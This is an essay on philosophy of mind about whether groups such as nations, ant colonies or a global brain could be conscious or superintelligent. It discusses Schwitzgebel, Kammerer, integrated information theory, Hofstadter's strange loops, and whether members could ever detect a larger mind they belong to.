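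If materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, meaning that it has a stream of experience in addition to those of its citizens.

Rabbits qualify because their brains and bodies are so like ours. Schwitzgebel defends the second premise by arguing that in a universe this large it would be strangely self-centred to think that only creatures with neurons could have experiences. He then invents two species to support the third. The supersquids of Sirius keep most of their brain in a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light. They can detach the tentacles and send them hunting across the sea without interrupting their thinking. The antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. They think about ten times more slowly than we do, and they greatly enjoy Shakespeare, although none of the insects knows anything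 about his plays.

Schwitzgebel reaches the fourth premise by imagining a less intelligent relative of the supersquid, with detachable limbs and roughly the mind of a rabbit. He argues that whatever reason we have for thinking rabbits are conscious applies to this animal too.

The fifth premise concerns what the United States does. Its army goes around mountains, its census counts its population, its diplomats announce its positions, and it watches for asteroids. It threatens other countries, makes peace with them and sometimes fights them again. Schwitzgebel asks whether all this involves less information, coordination or intelligence than a hamster has. He answers the objection that a country is not an organism by arguing that countries feed and defend themselves, and even reproduce by splitting, as Britain did when it produced the United States.

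Schwitzgebel claims only that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true, and he leaves readers to decide how to respond. In *New Paper in Draft*, a blog post about an early draft, Schwitzgebel (2012) left four responses open. A reader could accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a good reason to make an exception of the United States, or become more sceptical about this kind of metaphysics. The later paper also considers denying that anyone is conscious, restricting consciousness to creatures with language, and restricting it to creatures with neurons. He finds the first at least as bizarre as a conscious country. The second would exclude human infants but perhaps not the United States, which issues statements, and the third would exclude the aliens.

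The fourth premise seems to me the easiest to doubt, but the doubt can be put without any appeal to taste.

We think rabbits are conscious because they are built like us, and we would think the supersquids conscious because they behave like us and describe their experiences. The United States resembles us in neither way, since its structure is unlike a brain's and its spokespeople never describe what it is like to be a country. The rabbit-like squid seems to show that something can be conscious without either resemblance. But we may be willing to call it conscious only because its cleverer relatives can tell us about experiences that arise in the same kind of body, and a country has no such relatives.

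Schwitzgebel also discusses objections from three other philosophers. Andy Clark had argued that consciousness requires fast, precisely timed activity across many neurons at once, which a country lacks. Schwitzgebel replies that this would also exclude slow-thinking aliens, however intelligently they behaved. Fred Dretske objected that a country's representations depend on the intentions of other conscious beings, as a thermometer's reading does. But citizens are parts of their country, while the people who use a thermometer are outside it. Daniel Dennett thought that calling a country conscious was misleading more than simply false, because its behaviour and structure are so unlike a person's. Schwitzgebel accepts that a country's anger need not feel like ours, since it lacks bodily reactions such as blood rushing to the head.

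Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the abilities of the United States may come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the relations among them. In an imagined creature called an anthead, two intelligent beings in the hump steer the animal by talking to each other. Each may be conscious, but there seems little reason to attribute a third consciousness to the pair. Schwitzgebel answers that 300 million people exchange far more information than two do. He adds that specialised parts of a rabbit's brain may also do most of the processing needed to spot a snake before they pass on the result. This is a fair reply about organisation, but a person can think alone, whereas those parts cannot spot a snake without the rest of the rabbit.

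Schwitzgebel's argument also applies less well to humanity than to the United States. He says the United States does more things than any individual, but that this may not be true of humanity as a whole. Humanity has nobody to threaten or sign treaties with, as a country does.

### Can a conscious whole have conscious parts?

The quickest way to rule out a conscious nation is to adopt an anti-nesting principle, which says that a conscious whole cannot have conscious parts, or cannot have them in certain roles. The philosopher Hilary Putnam adopted one in the 1960s, stipulating that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can each feel pain separately. He wanted to avoid saying that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single being. Schwitzgebel complains that Putnam never explained what was wrong with saying that.

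Block had already pointed out an awkward consequence of Putnam's principle. If tiny conscious creatures entered a person's brain and each took over the work of a neuron, the principle implies that the person would no longer feel anything, even though they would go on talking and complaining about headaches as before. Roelofs (2019) argues more generally against such principles in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, claiming that the consciousness of ants would not prevent their colony from being conscious, and that a conscious colony would not imply that its ants felt nothing.

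François Kammerer proposed a more careful principle in a 2015 reply to Schwitzgebel, and *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel, 2016) quotes it in full. Kammerer says that a whole whose organisation would normally make it conscious is not conscious if at least one of its parts plays a role that requires the part to have conscious mental states about the whole, and the whole would lose that organisation without some part in that role. Roughly, if a country acts as though it were conscious only because its citizens consciously think about it, then the country is not conscious.

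This handles several cases well. The insects in an anthead don't think about the anthead, so it may be conscious. A person whose brain contains minute creatures may also be conscious, as long as the creatures don't need to think about that person. A car and its driver don't form an additional conscious being, because the driver has to think about where the car is going. The United States seems to resemble the car, since soldiers, voters and diplomats often act as they do because they are thinking about the country.

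Schwitzgebel raises three concerns. The first is that Kammerer's principle still allows some groups of people to be conscious. It might even allow the United States to be conscious, because Schwitzgebel uses the name for a scattered object made up of people and perhaps their computers and roads, while citizens who think of the United States may have in mind its government or territory instead.

His next concern involves Leo, who manages video feeds from an ocean trench for a conscious group. On Monday Leo knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns of it but carries on as before. On Wednesday he feels depressed and nearly stops, but continues only because he doesn't want the group to lose its view of the trench. By Thursday he has recovered and no longer needs this motive. If Leo's thought about the group was "required" on Wednesday, the group lost its visual experience of the trench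 that day and regained it on Thursday, although the video feeds never changed. Kammerer could use a stricter meaning of "required", but if it is too strict, his principle may never apply.

Finally, Schwitzgebel suspects that the principle is ad hoc. Kammerer defends it by saying that we should not attribute consciousness to a group when the mental states of its members already explain what it does. Schwitzgebel replies that the same reasoning might lead us to deny that people are conscious, since the workings of their cells could in principle explain what they do. A group-level explanation can also be simpler. We can say that an army landed at a particular beach because the beach offered the clearest route to the capital, which is much shorter than listing the motives of every general and private.

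Kammerer's principle rules out consciousness in a whole only when its members need conscious thoughts about that whole. People who had no idea that they belonged to a larger mind could not have such thoughts, so the principle would not prevent that mind from being conscious. It is therefore a much stronger objection to conscious countries, since citizens know about their countries, than to a global brain that its members do not recognise.

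### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others, counts against both. According to the theory, a system's consciousness depends on how far the system works as a whole, which is measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). In the simplified version List explains, one divides the system's parts into two groups, A and B, holds A's present state fixed, sets B's state at random, and measures how uncertain A's next state becomes. This shows how much A depends on B. One then does the same with A and B exchanged, adds the two results, and repeats the process for every possible division. Φ is the total for the division whose total is smallest relative to the size of its smaller group.

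For example, if two switches always copy each other's last position, setting one at random makes the other's next position completely uncertain (one bit). The same holds in the other direction, so Φ is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. If each switch instead reverses its own position and ignores the other, randomising one has no effect on the other, and Φ is 0.

List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in real organisations. Their departments work fairly independently. A board of directors would still function to some extent if some members chose at random. And most of the information processing takes place inside individual people. He concludes that an organisation's Φ would not come close to that of a mouse. Nobody has calculated Φ for a company or a mouse's brain, so this is an informed guess, but it seems a good one. Humanity would probably do no better, since it divides easily into large regions whose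 inhabitants depend much more on one another than on people elsewhere.

Under the theory's exclusion postulate, as *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) explains, overlapping sets of units may all have some integrated information, but only the set with the most is conscious. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) restates this as a rule that each element can belong to only one conscious system at a time. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch apply the postulate to two people talking. The pair form a larger system, but it is much less integrated than either of their brains, so there are two conscious beings and not three. They illustrate this with five small systems that together form a larger one. Only the small ones would be conscious, because each has a Φ of 0.19 and the larger system has a Φ of only 0.03.

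Schwitzgebel finds it odd that the theory attributes a tiny amount of consciousness to a single light-sensitive diode but none to a nation. He also imagines an election with so many questions on the ballot that the electorate becomes more integrated than any voter's brain. The electorate would then become conscious and all the voters would lose consciousness, though they would go on talking and voting as usual. One extra postal vote might be enough to cause the change. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017), which applies the measure to groups of people and computers, notes the same consequence and suggests weakening or dropping the postulate.

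If the postulate is correct, though, anyone who is having an experience can conclude that the neurons producing it are not also part of a larger conscious system, such as a global brain. A conscious global brain could still exist if it consisted only of machines. This inference depends on the postulate, which many people have no independent reason to accept.

*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a geometrical measure of a group's consciousness, based on how well its members understand one another. It represents each communicating agent as a point and joins the pairs that understand each other. If three agents also share an understanding as a trio, it fills in the triangle between them. An unfilled triangle is a hole, and on this proposal a more conscious group has fewer holes. The paper adds that agents with complete access to one another's internal states would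 not develop a genuine collective identity, because they would never have to infer what the others meant. The proposed measure may turn out to be useful for measuring cooperation, but calling it a measure of consciousness assumes that close mutual understanding produces experience, which is the point in dispute.

Anyone who believes in group experience also has to explain how it relates to the experiences of the members. This is a version of the combination problem, the problem of how many small experiences could make up a single larger one. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that a group's experience would probably differ substantially from those of its members. For example, a stadium full of cheering people need not produce one enormous feeling of joy.

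### Whether the whole could have interests

None of this affects step 3 of the argument, which concerns performance, so a society could in principle be superintelligent and feel nothing. It could also have feelings without being very intelligent, and Schwitzgebel's argument requires the United States to be only about as intelligent as a rabbit.

Consciousness matters much more when someone claims that the whole has interests of its own. List and Pettit hold that companies should answer for what they do, such as spilling oil, but should not have the same rights as people. They think a company should have a right only if that right protects or benefits individuals. List thinks that groups probably have no conscious experience, and that this supports treating them differently from people.

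In *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, Takahashi (2026) disagrees with the usual assumption behind such views, that only something capable of experience can have well-being. Suppose a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. Its employees and shareholders are better off, but we might say the decision was bad for the company. Many philosophers think people's lives go well when they get what they want, whether or not they feel any pleasure. If so, Takahashi argues, a company that has goals can also do well or badly, even if it feels nothing.

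He proposes a weaker requirement, that something can have well-being only if it can have experiences itself or has a part that has well-being. This rules out chairs but allows companies, because they have people in them. He compares a company with an apple, which is red because its outer parts are red. But wholes do not always share the properties of their parts. A crowd of light people can be heavy, for example. The weaker requirement also seems to give the people a strange role. A fully automated company with no conscious parts could not have well-being however many goals it achieved, but it could if it employed one person with well-being, such as a caretaker.

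Even if Takahashi is right, his argument gives little reason to think that humanity has interests as a single being. He discusses organised groups with some way of making decisions, which humanity as a whole lacks. What happens to humanity could still matter enormously because of how it affects individual people.

In Spencer's view, an animal's parts may rightly serve the whole. A society would not be entitled to the same service from its members just by becoming superintelligent. It would also have to be able to feel, or something like Takahashi's view would have to be correct. Otherwise, anyone who asked people to make sacrifices for the society would have to say which people, or other creatures that can feel, would be better off for it.

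## Hofstadter on minds that refer to themselves

Hofstadter's *Ant Fugue*, a dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), imagines in detail the situation that steps 4 and 5 of the argument describe, in which a group thinks, its members have no idea that it does, and an outsider can tell. The outsider is Dr. Anteater, who eats ants but considers himself a friend of ant colonies. He says the arrangement is good for him and for the colony, and he doesn't count the individual ants as a party to it. He takes for granted that the colony has a mind of its own, which Spencer denied of societies.

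### A colony that converses

The colony is called Aunt Hillary, and she and the Anteater talk in writing for hours at a time. He draws trails in the moist ground with a stick, the ants follow them, and after a while a new trail starts to form somewhere else. When it is complete, he reads it as her reply.

When Achilles hears about this, he concludes that the colony must contain some amazingly smart ants. The Anteater tells him that the ants are all "as dumb as can be" and that Achilles is confusing them with the colony. The Tortoise adds that nobody expects individual brain cells to be intelligent just because a person can hold a conversation.

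The Anteater then explains the colony from the bottom up. An ant that finds food tries to attract others, and more come when there is more food. If too few come to form a team, the colony ignores the food. Some teams, which he calls signals, carry ants of a particular caste, or specialism, to where the colony needs them. As a signal travels, its ants touch and smell the ants they pass. The team stays together until it reaches a place where its members can be useful, then breaks up.

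Signals therefore keep changing how the castes are distributed, and that distribution guides the signals. Because the colony's needs depend on its surroundings, the distribution comes to reflect the outside world. Teams also combine into larger teams, and the Anteater calls those at a high enough level "symbols". Each symbol stands for something, and Aunt Hillary's thoughts consist of symbols triggering one another.

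The ants' movements make sense as thoughts only at this level. The Anteater compares the colony to *The Pickwick Papers*. A reader who assigned one idea to the letter "t", another to "h" and a third to "e" would get nonsense, because the novel's meaning begins with words. The letters are necessary, but someone summarising the plot would not mention them.

The Anteater guesses that a signal corresponds to the firing of a neuron, but his host, the Crab, thinks an ant colony and a brain need only match from the level of symbols upwards. If the Crab is right, it matters less how closely a person resembles a neuron or how many links each has, and a defender of the global brain would have to find something in society that works as a symbol.

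### Purposes that an ant cannot find

In *Ant Fugue*, Achilles asks how a signal, which is a team of ants, knows where to go, and learns that it doesn't. He comes to see that a signal has no purpose from an ant's point of view. A typical ant in the team wanders until it feels like stopping, its teammates usually feel the same, and the team breaks up. From the colony's point of view, however, the team has delivered workers to a place that was short of them.

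The Crab thinks that anyone who leaves out the colony's point of view misses part of the explanation. The Anteater replies that someone watching a film of the ants' evolution, sped up a billion times, would see these mechanisms appear like bubbles in boiling water and would not need to mention purpose. He admits he finds it hard to think on that scale for long, and says his own brain can be viewed in the same two ways.

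This caution is useful to both sides of the argument about society. A citizen who finds no trace of a larger purpose in her own job has learned little about whether one exists, and neither has an economist who finds it convenient to talk about what "the market wants". List's standard is more demanding, since it requires us to check whether we can explain the group's behaviour without the purpose.

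Aunt Hillary is also not identical to her ants. A signal may lose ants along the way and pick up others of the same caste, so it often arrives with hardly any of the ants it started with. Her ants once made up a different colony, Johant Sebastiant Fermant, a mathematician who also composed music. A thunderstorm scattered them, and Fermant died even though the ants survived. When they organised themselves again, they became Aunt Hillary, who has a different character. If people were parts of a larger mind, it too could die without anyone being killed, and we could not identify it from a complete list of its members.

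### What the Anteater can see

The Anteater is the model for the outside observer in step 5. His advantage comes partly from being outside the colony and partly from long practice at reading colonies. Achilles is outside too, but the Anteater says that if Achilles watched Aunt Hillary while the Anteater came to visit, he would probably see only ants changing places. The Anteater would see several symbols become active and form the thought that her charming friend had come again.

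He can also check his reading by asking a question and seeing whether the answer fits. While a trail is forming, he tries to guess how it will continue, and he is usually wrong. This suggests he isn't just reading his own thoughts into the ants, because then he would seldom be surprised.

When Achilles remarks that no ant would like this theory, the Anteater answers, "Well, I never met an ant with a high-level point of view." But ants are limited both by being inside the colony and by being stupid, and people in a global brain would share only the first limitation. According to the Anteater, conscious systems perceive themselves only at the level of symbols, so Aunt Hillary cannot observe her ants, just as we cannot feel our neurons fire. A global brain of this kind might be as ignorant of us as we were of it, much as Poe imagined.

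Hofstadter does not explain how trails could acquire a grammar, or which rules would make stupid ants produce sensible replies. Aunt Hillary makes it easier to imagine a group mind that its members cannot see, but the dialogue is fiction and is not evidence that such a mind exists.

### A symbol for oneself

The Anteater also says that every conscious system has symbols representing its own state, and that these symbols are part of the state they represent. Hofstadter considered this idea the main message of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* but thought that readers had largely missed it. He tried again to explain it in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007).

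Hofstadter's theory begins with ordinary feedback. If someone points a video camera at the screen that displays its picture, the screen shows a corridor of screens within screens. The screen depicts itself, but nothing in the equipment represents the screen as an object. A brain also sorts what it sees into symbols for objects, places and people. Cass explains in *Two minds* that a strange loop can keep adding symbols for anything, so it can eventually have a symbol for itself, which in a person is called "I".

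The "I" is a model of the person, and it also influences what the person does. A man who thinks of himself as shy turns down an invitation to give a speech. If a friend persuades him to accept the next one and the audience laughs at his jokes, he may come to think of himself as less shy and accept the third. Hofstadter describes this cycle in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*. A person acts, gets feedback from the world and absorbs it, and then "the updated 'you' makes more decisions".

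This loop is strange because it crosses levels of description. We can say that the man declined because certain neurons fired, or because he thinks he is shy. Hofstadter defends the second kind of explanation with an imaginary computer made of toppling dominoes, which looks for the factors of a number. Someone enters 641, and at the end one particular domino is still standing. An observer could list every domino that fell, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review in Physics World, finds this convincing but complains that Hofstadter later abandons it by saying that physical law alone determines what matter does. The two claims seem compatible, since physical law determines how each domino falls, and the fact that 641 is prime explains why any properly built machine of this design would leave that domino standing.

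The self-model includes hopes and regrets but not neurons. Hofstadter concludes that the "I" is shorthand for countless tiny events, which the brain mistakes for a single thing with physical effects, and he even calls it a hallucination. Landsman (2007), in a review also titled *I Am a Strange Loop*, doubts that the word "hallucination" adds anything. A hot kettle can scald us even though its temperature, like the "I", disappears when we look at molecules one at a time.

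Hofstadter thinks selfhood comes in degrees. A mosquito has next to none, a dog has some, and a human baby takes years to develop a full self. He proposes a playful unit for it, the huneker, and assigns an average adult 100. A society might also have a small degree of selfhood.

### Gödel's sentence

Hofstadter took the idea of a strange loop from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerned the system of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to give mathematics a secure foundation and had carefully excluded sentences that refer to themselves. Gödel found a way to bring such sentences back using only arithmetic.

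Gödel gave every formula a number. Suppose the sign "0" has the code 6 and the sign "=" has the code 5. To encode the formula "0 = 0", we take the first three prime numbers and raise each to the code of the matching sign, which gives 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 243,000,000. Since a number has only one set of prime factors, anyone can work back from 243,000,000 to the formula. Facts about the number therefore correspond to facts about the formula. For example, 243,000,000 is divisible by 2⁶ but not by 2⁷, so the formula begins with "0".

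A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number too, and whether one formula follows from others becomes a question about how their numbers are related. Gödel used this to build a formula about numbers that, when decoded, amounts to "This formula cannot be proved in this system." If the system could prove this formula, it would have proved a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, it cannot prove the formula, and the formula is therefore true.

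Hofstadter was struck that self-reference could arise from meaningless marks, in a system designed to exclude it. He thought selves arise from lifeless matter in the same way. In his analogy, the marks correspond to physical events in the brain, and Gödel's second way of reading the marks corresponds to the level of symbols.

### Objections to the theory

Landsman points out that the parallel is imperfect. Gödel's loop closes because statements at the higher level are about the formal system at the bottom. In the brain, according to Hofstadter, the higher level represents itself but not the neurons. Neuroscientists do think about neurons, but Landsman notes that their papers neither explain consciousness nor produce it.

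A theory can be good even if an analogy for it is imperfect, but Hofstadter gives his theory little other support. Landsman found no reference in the book to a serious laboratory experiment, and no attempt to show how a brain could sustain such a loop. He considers the book's reliance on analogy and metaphor a serious weakness, although he also found profound insights in it.

The reviewer in Physics World disputes the step from self-reference to consciousness. Gödel's formulas refer to themselves but are not conscious, and most of our conscious thoughts are not about ourselves. Someone absorbed in a football match is having vivid experiences but may not think "I" for minutes at a time. The reviewer thinks the ability to represent anything at all matters more, because it includes the ability to represent oneself, while something that can represent itself may be unable to represent much else.

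The same reviewer judges claims to understand consciousness largely by whether they could help someone write an artificially intelligent program. Hofstadter's ideas did lead to programs, including Copycat, which his research group developed. His student James Marshall later extended it into Metacat, which keeps a record of its own activity and can detect when it is stuck repeating itself. Metacat has a simple self-model that influences what it does, but there is no more reason to think it feels anything than there was with Copycat. Hofstadter's theory may well explain how a system can come to treat itself as one thing among others and act accordingly, but it has not explained why doing so should feel like anything.

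Cass doubts that we can ignore what a mind is made of. Hofstadter compares thinking to the behaviour of a gas, which physicists can predict from temperature and pressure without following the molecules. But a brain has about a trillion times fewer components than a whiff of gas, and engineers know that simplifications tend to fail as components become fewer and smaller. The objection is stronger for humanity, which has fewer people than a brain has neurons. One person can also change the course of events, as the assassin who helped to start the First World War did, whereas one molecule cannot noticeably change the temperature of a room.

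### A country's picture of itself

Hofstadter extended his theory beyond the single person, but only to people who know each other well. He argued that partners come to run rough copies of each other's minds, and that the couple becomes something more than two individuals. He sometimes thought of himself and his late wife, Carol, as "one individual with two bodies". Nobody could carry even rough copies of eight billion people, so a society would have to represent itself in some other way. The suggestion that its records and statistics serve as its self-model follows Hofstadter's theory fairly closely, though he did not make it himself. He did find strange loops in government, as when President Nixon said he would obey only a "definitive" Supreme Court ruling and then claimed the right to decide what was definitive.

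A census gives a country a picture of itself. As with the shy man, that picture affects what the country does, which then changes the picture. The United States counts its people every ten years and uses the count to divide the seats in the House of Representatives among the states. After the 2020 census, Texas gained two seats and California lost one. The new House passes laws that affect where people choose to live, and the next census counts the result.

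Economic statistics complete the loop more quickly. A central bank sees that inflation is too high and raises interest rates, borrowers spend less, and inflation falls. Such figures can influence events even when they are wrong. In 1976, forecasts showed that the British government would have to borrow heavily, so it asked the International Monetary Fund for a loan and cut its spending. Denis Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, later wrote that accurate forecasts would have made the loan unnecessary. The government had acted on a mistaken picture of the country's finances, as a person may act on a mistaken belief about himself.

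To be correct, a forecast may even have to account for its own effect on what it predicts. Suppose that a flu epidemic will infect 90,000 people in a city if nobody expects it, and that people's precautions will prevent one case for every two that officials predict. If the officials predict 90,000 cases, precautions will prevent 45,000, and only 45,000 will occur. If they predict 60,000, precautions will prevent 30,000, and the remaining 60,000 will occur as predicted.

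Histories affect people over generations. After 1871, French schoolchildren learned that Germany had taken the provinces of Alsace and Lorraine from them. Some of those children later fought in the war in which France won the provinces back.

*Ant Fugue* contains a good objection to this. The Anteater distinguishes the active symbols in a brain or colony, which trigger one another, from passive symbols such as words on a page, which do nothing until someone reads them. Passive symbols get their meaning from the active symbols in the reader's head. A census table is passive because it changes nothing until an official or a voter understands it. The understanding therefore appears to belong to people and not to the country.

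Computers weaken this objection a little, because they let numbers trigger further events without a reader. When the official inflation figure rises, software can increase millions of pensions that the law ties to it, and trading programs can buy or sell bonds before anyone has read the figure. But programmers and legislators decided in advance what each number should trigger, and a figure that raises pensions cannot then prompt a new idea about old age, as the symbols in a person's head can.

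### One self-model or many?

According to Hofstadter, a brain can host rough copies of other people's selves, but its own "I" always dominates. It is hard to find anything that dominates world society in this way. Nearly two hundred countries keep their own accounts and teach their own histories, often with incompatible versions of the same war. Companies, churches and political parties have their own pictures of the world and their place in it. Even within one country, a government and its opposition can describe the nation very differently from the same unemployment figures.

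People also have inconsistent ideas about themselves. Someone can think of himself as generous at Christmas and as careful with money in January. But he has one body and one bank account, so he has to reconcile the two ideas when he decides what to spend. A state similarly has to reconcile rival pictures of itself when it adopts a single budget, and the sailing club does the same on a smaller scale in its minutes. States and clubs therefore have a fair claim to a self-model, although it is much poorer than a person's.

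Humanity's claim is weaker because it has many self-descriptions but no dominant one that guides its behaviour as a whole. The United Nations estimates the world's population, and climate scientists from many countries jointly assess how fast the planet is warming. These descriptions of the whole do change what people do, but mainly through separate governments, each of which weighs the global figures against its own interests.

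This counts against the idea that humanity is a single self, but not much against step 5, because a system can be intelligent without having a symbol for itself. Copycat is one example.

### Could its members read it?

Anyone who claims that society has a self like a person's, as well as intelligence, needs Hofstadter's theory or something like it. But the theory makes it harder to argue that we could not recognise that larger self. If society's self-model consists of censuses, national accounts, histories and forecasts, it is in documents that its members write and can read. The ants in Aunt Hillary, Hofstadter's fictional ant colony, have no such access to the colony's view of itself.

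Someone could read these documents without recognising a mind. A clerk who copied out the 1851 census of Great Britain might have learned the number of shoemakers in Leeds without suspecting that he was handling part of the country's description of itself. But he would have had the evidence in front of him, and someone who explained Hofstadter's theory to him could have pointed to it. In this respect he was more like Achilles, who could learn to read an ant colony with enough practice, than like an ant.

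A defender of the hidden mind can reply that the documents are not the real self-model. Aunt Hillary's self-model exists in the arrangement of her ants, and according to the Crab, the meaning of that arrangement is invisible at lower levels. Society's self-model might similarly exist only in patterns across millions of acts, such as which trades people enter, what they pay for bread and whom they telephone. No one writes these patterns down as a description of society, and each person sees only a few of the acts. Members might then be unable to recognise the self-model, even if they read every official report.

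This reply keeps the mind hidden, but it makes the claim that it exists much harder to support. Patterns that reflect the state of a system are common. The distribution of trees in a forest reflects the rainfall and soil and affects which seedlings survive, but few people would say that the forest has an idea of itself. A self-model has to represent the system, so it must be possible for the model to be wrong. The British borrowing forecasts met this condition, because the government acted on them as if they were true when they were not. Anyone who claims that a pattern hidden in millions of acts is a self-model would have to say what it represents about society and what society would do if the pattern misrepresented it.

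## Whether a part must be able to perceive the whole

Members of a superintelligence would not necessarily know they belonged to it, because parts need not perceive the whole (step 4 of the argument). This is the usual answer to the objection that we need not search for a hidden mind because we would already know if we were part of one.

People sometimes read too much into this answer and treat the fact that we don't perceive a larger whole as a hint that one exists.

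### What noticing nothing is worth

Suppose that, before considering what anybody has noticed, we give a 10% probability to humanity being part of a superintelligence. Suppose also that its members would have a 95% chance of missing it if it existed, and would notice nothing if it didn't. These numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce does not depend on them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the superintelligence exists, and a 95% chance that its members would miss it if it did. The probability that it exists and they miss it is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the probability that it does not exist is 0.90. If members have noticed nothing, the probability that it exists is therefore 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.90), or about 9.5%. If they would miss it only 20% of the time, that probability falls to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%.

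| Chance that members would miss it | Probability that it exists, once they have noticed nothing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 2.2% |

The probability never rises above the 10% we started with. Someone who says "we would know" is assuming a number near the bottom of the left-hand column, and step 4 is a reason to consider one near the top. Step 4 can be a reason to keep a belief that somebody already had good grounds for, but it isn't evidence for that belief, so a person who began at one in a million would end no higher than that.

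Noticing nothing could be evidence for a superintelligence only if people were more likely to notice nothing when one existed than when none did. That might happen if people often imagined superintelligences when none existed, and a real one discouraged such talk to stay hidden. But books about the global brain have been on sale since 1982, so any such effort has not worked well.

Some people claim to have noticed something, as Russell did in 2007, and their claims should be assessed in the same way. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody would make such a claim if the superintelligence existed, and an 80% chance if it did not. Hearing the claim then raises the probability that it exists from 10% to only about 11%. The chance of hearing such a claim without a superintelligence is probably high, because people were comparing societies to living bodies more than two thousand years before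 anyone built a computer.

### "Need not" and "cannot"

The reason members would miss the superintelligence also matters. Suppose they have an independent 5% chance of noticing it each year. The chance of missing it for 50 years is then 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 0.077, and 50 years of silence would lower our 10% to about 0.8%. But if something about human beings permanently prevents them from noticing, silence after the first year gives us no further evidence. Someone who wants to defend the hidden superintelligence despite a long silence is therefore tempted to move from claiming that members need not perceive it to claiming that they cannot.

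The examples of ants and neurons do not show that being part of a whole prevents something from perceiving it. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, point out that a neuron is aware neither of its own internal processes, nor of its neighbour's, nor of the goal it serves. But it would be just as unaware of a brain in somebody else's head, so its ignorance comes from being a neuron rather than from being a part. Teams and businesses are also collective intelligences, and their members have varying degrees of awareness, just as a violinist can hear the orchestra she plays in.

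A more general argument for "cannot" is that a part is smaller than the whole, so it can't contain a complete description of it. It's true that nobody could keep track of what eight billion people are doing, but recognising something rarely requires a complete description. People can recognise France from a small map that leaves out most of its detail. The argument also proves too much, because it implies that no outside observer with a human-sized brain could recognise the superintelligence either.

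Some members can even steer the whole. Harré and colleagues compare a leader inside a human group who changes how its members deal with one another to a scientist who changes how an organism grows by altering the signals between its cells. A union organiser who gets forty workplaces to stop work on the same Monday must have a fairly accurate picture of the union, yet she is still a member of it.

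The claim that a part cannot perceive the whole therefore has no general support. Some particular whole might still have features that prevent its members from perceiving it, and Schneider has thought about which features those could be.

### Schneider's ant

Schneider gives the example of a single ant, which has no conception of how its colony works, though ant and colony are each intelligent in their own way. Unlike the ant, she notes, people theorise about collective behaviour, such as that of markets, ecosystems and democracies. No one person fully understands macroeconomics, but economists know a good deal between them. Before they could begin, somebody had to recognise that this form of collective behaviour was worth studying, and she thinks we are only now at that point with AI networks.

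The qualification matters more than the ant example because people, unlike ants, can learn to study the whole they belong to. They once failed to notice the division of labour and later wrote long books about it. If economists understand the economy only collectively, then knowledge of the whole belongs to a group, and everyone else takes the group's word for it. The members of a superintelligence might recognise it in the same way, with thousands of specialists each vouching for a part and nobody seeing all of it.

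Schneider's thesis of system externalism is that a person may not know the nature of the larger cognitive system they are part of. This is a modest claim, because it describes only a possibility, and a person could know that the system exists without knowing its nature. The thesis also applies only to people who are already part of such a system, so it cannot be used to show that anyone is. Schneider uses her Global Brain Argument to reach that conclusion.

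Schneider's main reason for this is what she calls the network identification problem. Neither ordinary users nor specialists can easily tell where the network they are connected to begins and ends. One app may serve several AI networks that each use the data differently, so the networks overlap. For example, a woman might ask her phone for the quickest way to a clinic. The map company uses her request to estimate traffic, an advertiser uses it to guess at her health, and a government agency may use it to follow her movements. She has contributed to three systems but may know of only one, and on Schneider's account she could not say how many global brains she belongs to.

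Hidden state-run systems, which Schneider calls "shadow megasystems", make this worse. Anybody can try a public chatbot and get some idea of what it can do, but Schneider says she cannot tell how intelligent the hidden systems are or how closely they are connected to the public ones.

Unclear boundaries need not stop people from recognising a system. Sailors have been finding the Gulf Stream for centuries, although nobody can say exactly where it ends. But unclear boundaries do make it much harder to measure what a system can do. Before anyone can test what is left when the people are taken away, somebody has to say which people and machines to count. One way around this is to count everything. The Long Now Foundation's *Technium Unbound*, which introduces a talk by the writer Kevin Kelly, describes a planetary superorganism of 4 billion mobile phones, 80 quintillion transistor chips, a million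 miles of fibre-optic cable and 6 billion human minds. That boundary is easy to draw because it leaves open whether the things inside it do any thinking together.

Secrecy is a different sort of obstacle because it hides the whole from some members but not from others. Thousands of people at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium during the Second World War, and most of them did not know what it was for until they heard the news of Hiroshima. The directors of the project knew all along. A secret global brain would presumably also have some members who knew about it, such as the people who paid for its electricity.

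Gradual change might hide a system from everybody. Schneider borrows the story of the frog that fails to notice its water slowly coming to the boil, though she adds that real frogs apparently jump out. She is worried about people's growing dependence on chatbots, but people could also fail to notice a network becoming intelligent. If that took thirty years, nobody would notice a change from one day to the next. People who kept records could still compare the last year with the first.

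### Three ways of being outside

According to step 5, an observer outside the superintelligence in space, timescale or level of description might see what its members miss.

Heylighen observes that we see society only from the inside, so we tend to notice the differences and quarrels among its parts, whereas pictures from satellites and astronauts drew attention to the Earth as one coherent thing. The futurologist Joël de Rosnay turned this into a method for looking at very large things, which he called the "macroscope" by analogy with the microscope. He used it to follow the flows of matter, energy and information around the world. Height is not much use for detecting thought, however, because a photograph from orbit shows which cities have their lights on but not what anyone in them has decided. The astronauts who took the pictures also remained members of society, in contact with their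 colleagues on the ground.

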